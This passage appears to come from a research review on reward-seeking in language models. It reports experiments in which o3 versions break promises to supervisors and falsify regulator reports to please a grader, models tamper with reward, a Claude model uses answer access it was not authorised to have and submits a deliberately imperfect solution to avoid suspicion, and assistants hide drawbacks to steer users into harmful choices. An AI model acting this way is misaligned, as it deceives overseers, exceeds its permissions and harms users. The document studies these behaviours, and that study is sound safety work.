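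Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while the company's leadership insisted on honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then took the same test, in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could complete their programming task only by breaking the promise.

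They did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at improving its abilities, before any safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator. In some of its written reasoning, the model recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, considered what the grader would pass, and chose to deceive the supervisor.

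The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed little. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

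Højmark and colleagues checked the method by applying it to models they had trained to please one particular authority. The method correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. But a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three tests out of four, perhaps because the original model already did. The growth of the tendency during o3's training is therefore stronger evidence than its size at any one time. The results also come from versions without safety training, so they do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

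This is the best evidence so far against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves a system indifferent to reward. Another result also counts against that idea. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated by editing the tests for its programs. In a simple programming task, switching which style the grader preferred changed the original model's choice of style by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. The same comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller rise, from 2 to 15 points.

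The late version of o3 deceived a supervisor to get the result it predicted the grader would favor, but it did not try to change the grader. The experiment also cannot show whether a model follows the grader as an end in itself or to protect some other goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. Only the second would resemble Armstrong's motivated value selection.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, beginning with flattery, and tested whether it would go on to tamper directly with its own reward. It sometimes did, but Williams and colleagues describe such cases as very rare. Wen and colleagues point out that Denison's team had designed the rewards to guide the model towards misbehaviour. The experiment shows that learning to flatter can lead to reward tampering, but it is weak evidence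 about how often ordinary training would have this effect.

Developers have since reported related behaviour in stronger models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. To deceive anyone who might review the work, it then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In early training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted its answers. A monitor of its internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

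METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in an OpenAI security evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to learn how an automated program scored them, and only rarely by a wish to deceive people.

Højmark and colleagues explain why this tendency may be hard to remove. Developers usually correct a bad habit by adding training examples in which it earns less reward. A model that correctly anticipates its grader will do well on those examples too, so training will not penalise it. Another approach, inoculation prompting, narrows the gap between what the developers ask for and what the grader rewards, for example by telling the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable. Learning to cheat can make a model behave worse elsewhere, and inoculation prompting reduces this harm but does not always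 prevent it.

The tendency is also becoming harder to measure. When the researchers stated a grader's preference openly, some models recognised the test and sided with the user because they thought the test rewarded that. This makes them look indifferent to graders. Højmark and colleagues used fake documents partly to avoid this problem.

### Lasting change in what people value

Wen's evaluators accepted wrong answers about a passage or a program, but nobody measured whether their values changed. Another of Williams and colleagues' experiments comes closest to what Hibbard worried about. A simulated user unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, asked the assistant for advice. Users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users chose the harmful action.

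This experiment has the same structure as Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, in which a machine gains by changing the person who judges it. It shows that a network can learn to exploit such a change when the benefit comes within a reply or two. But the users were programs, and the researchers had decided in advance that the harmful action would please these users, which they acknowledged was unrealistic.

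The usual way of training on human feedback gives a model little chance to be rewarded for influencing people gradually. A paid rater typically judges an answer soon after reading it, and the model has no information about that particular person. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps. Better methods could make longer training stable. If a company then trained a model on ratings from returning users and gave it access to their earlier conversations, the model would have the time and information to influence them.

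The GPT-4o incident cannot show whether a system lastingly changes what people value, because the faulty version was in general use for only a few days. OpenAI found that the model's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. To detect a lasting change, researchers would need to record what people valued before they used a system, follow them for months and compare them with similar people who had not used it.
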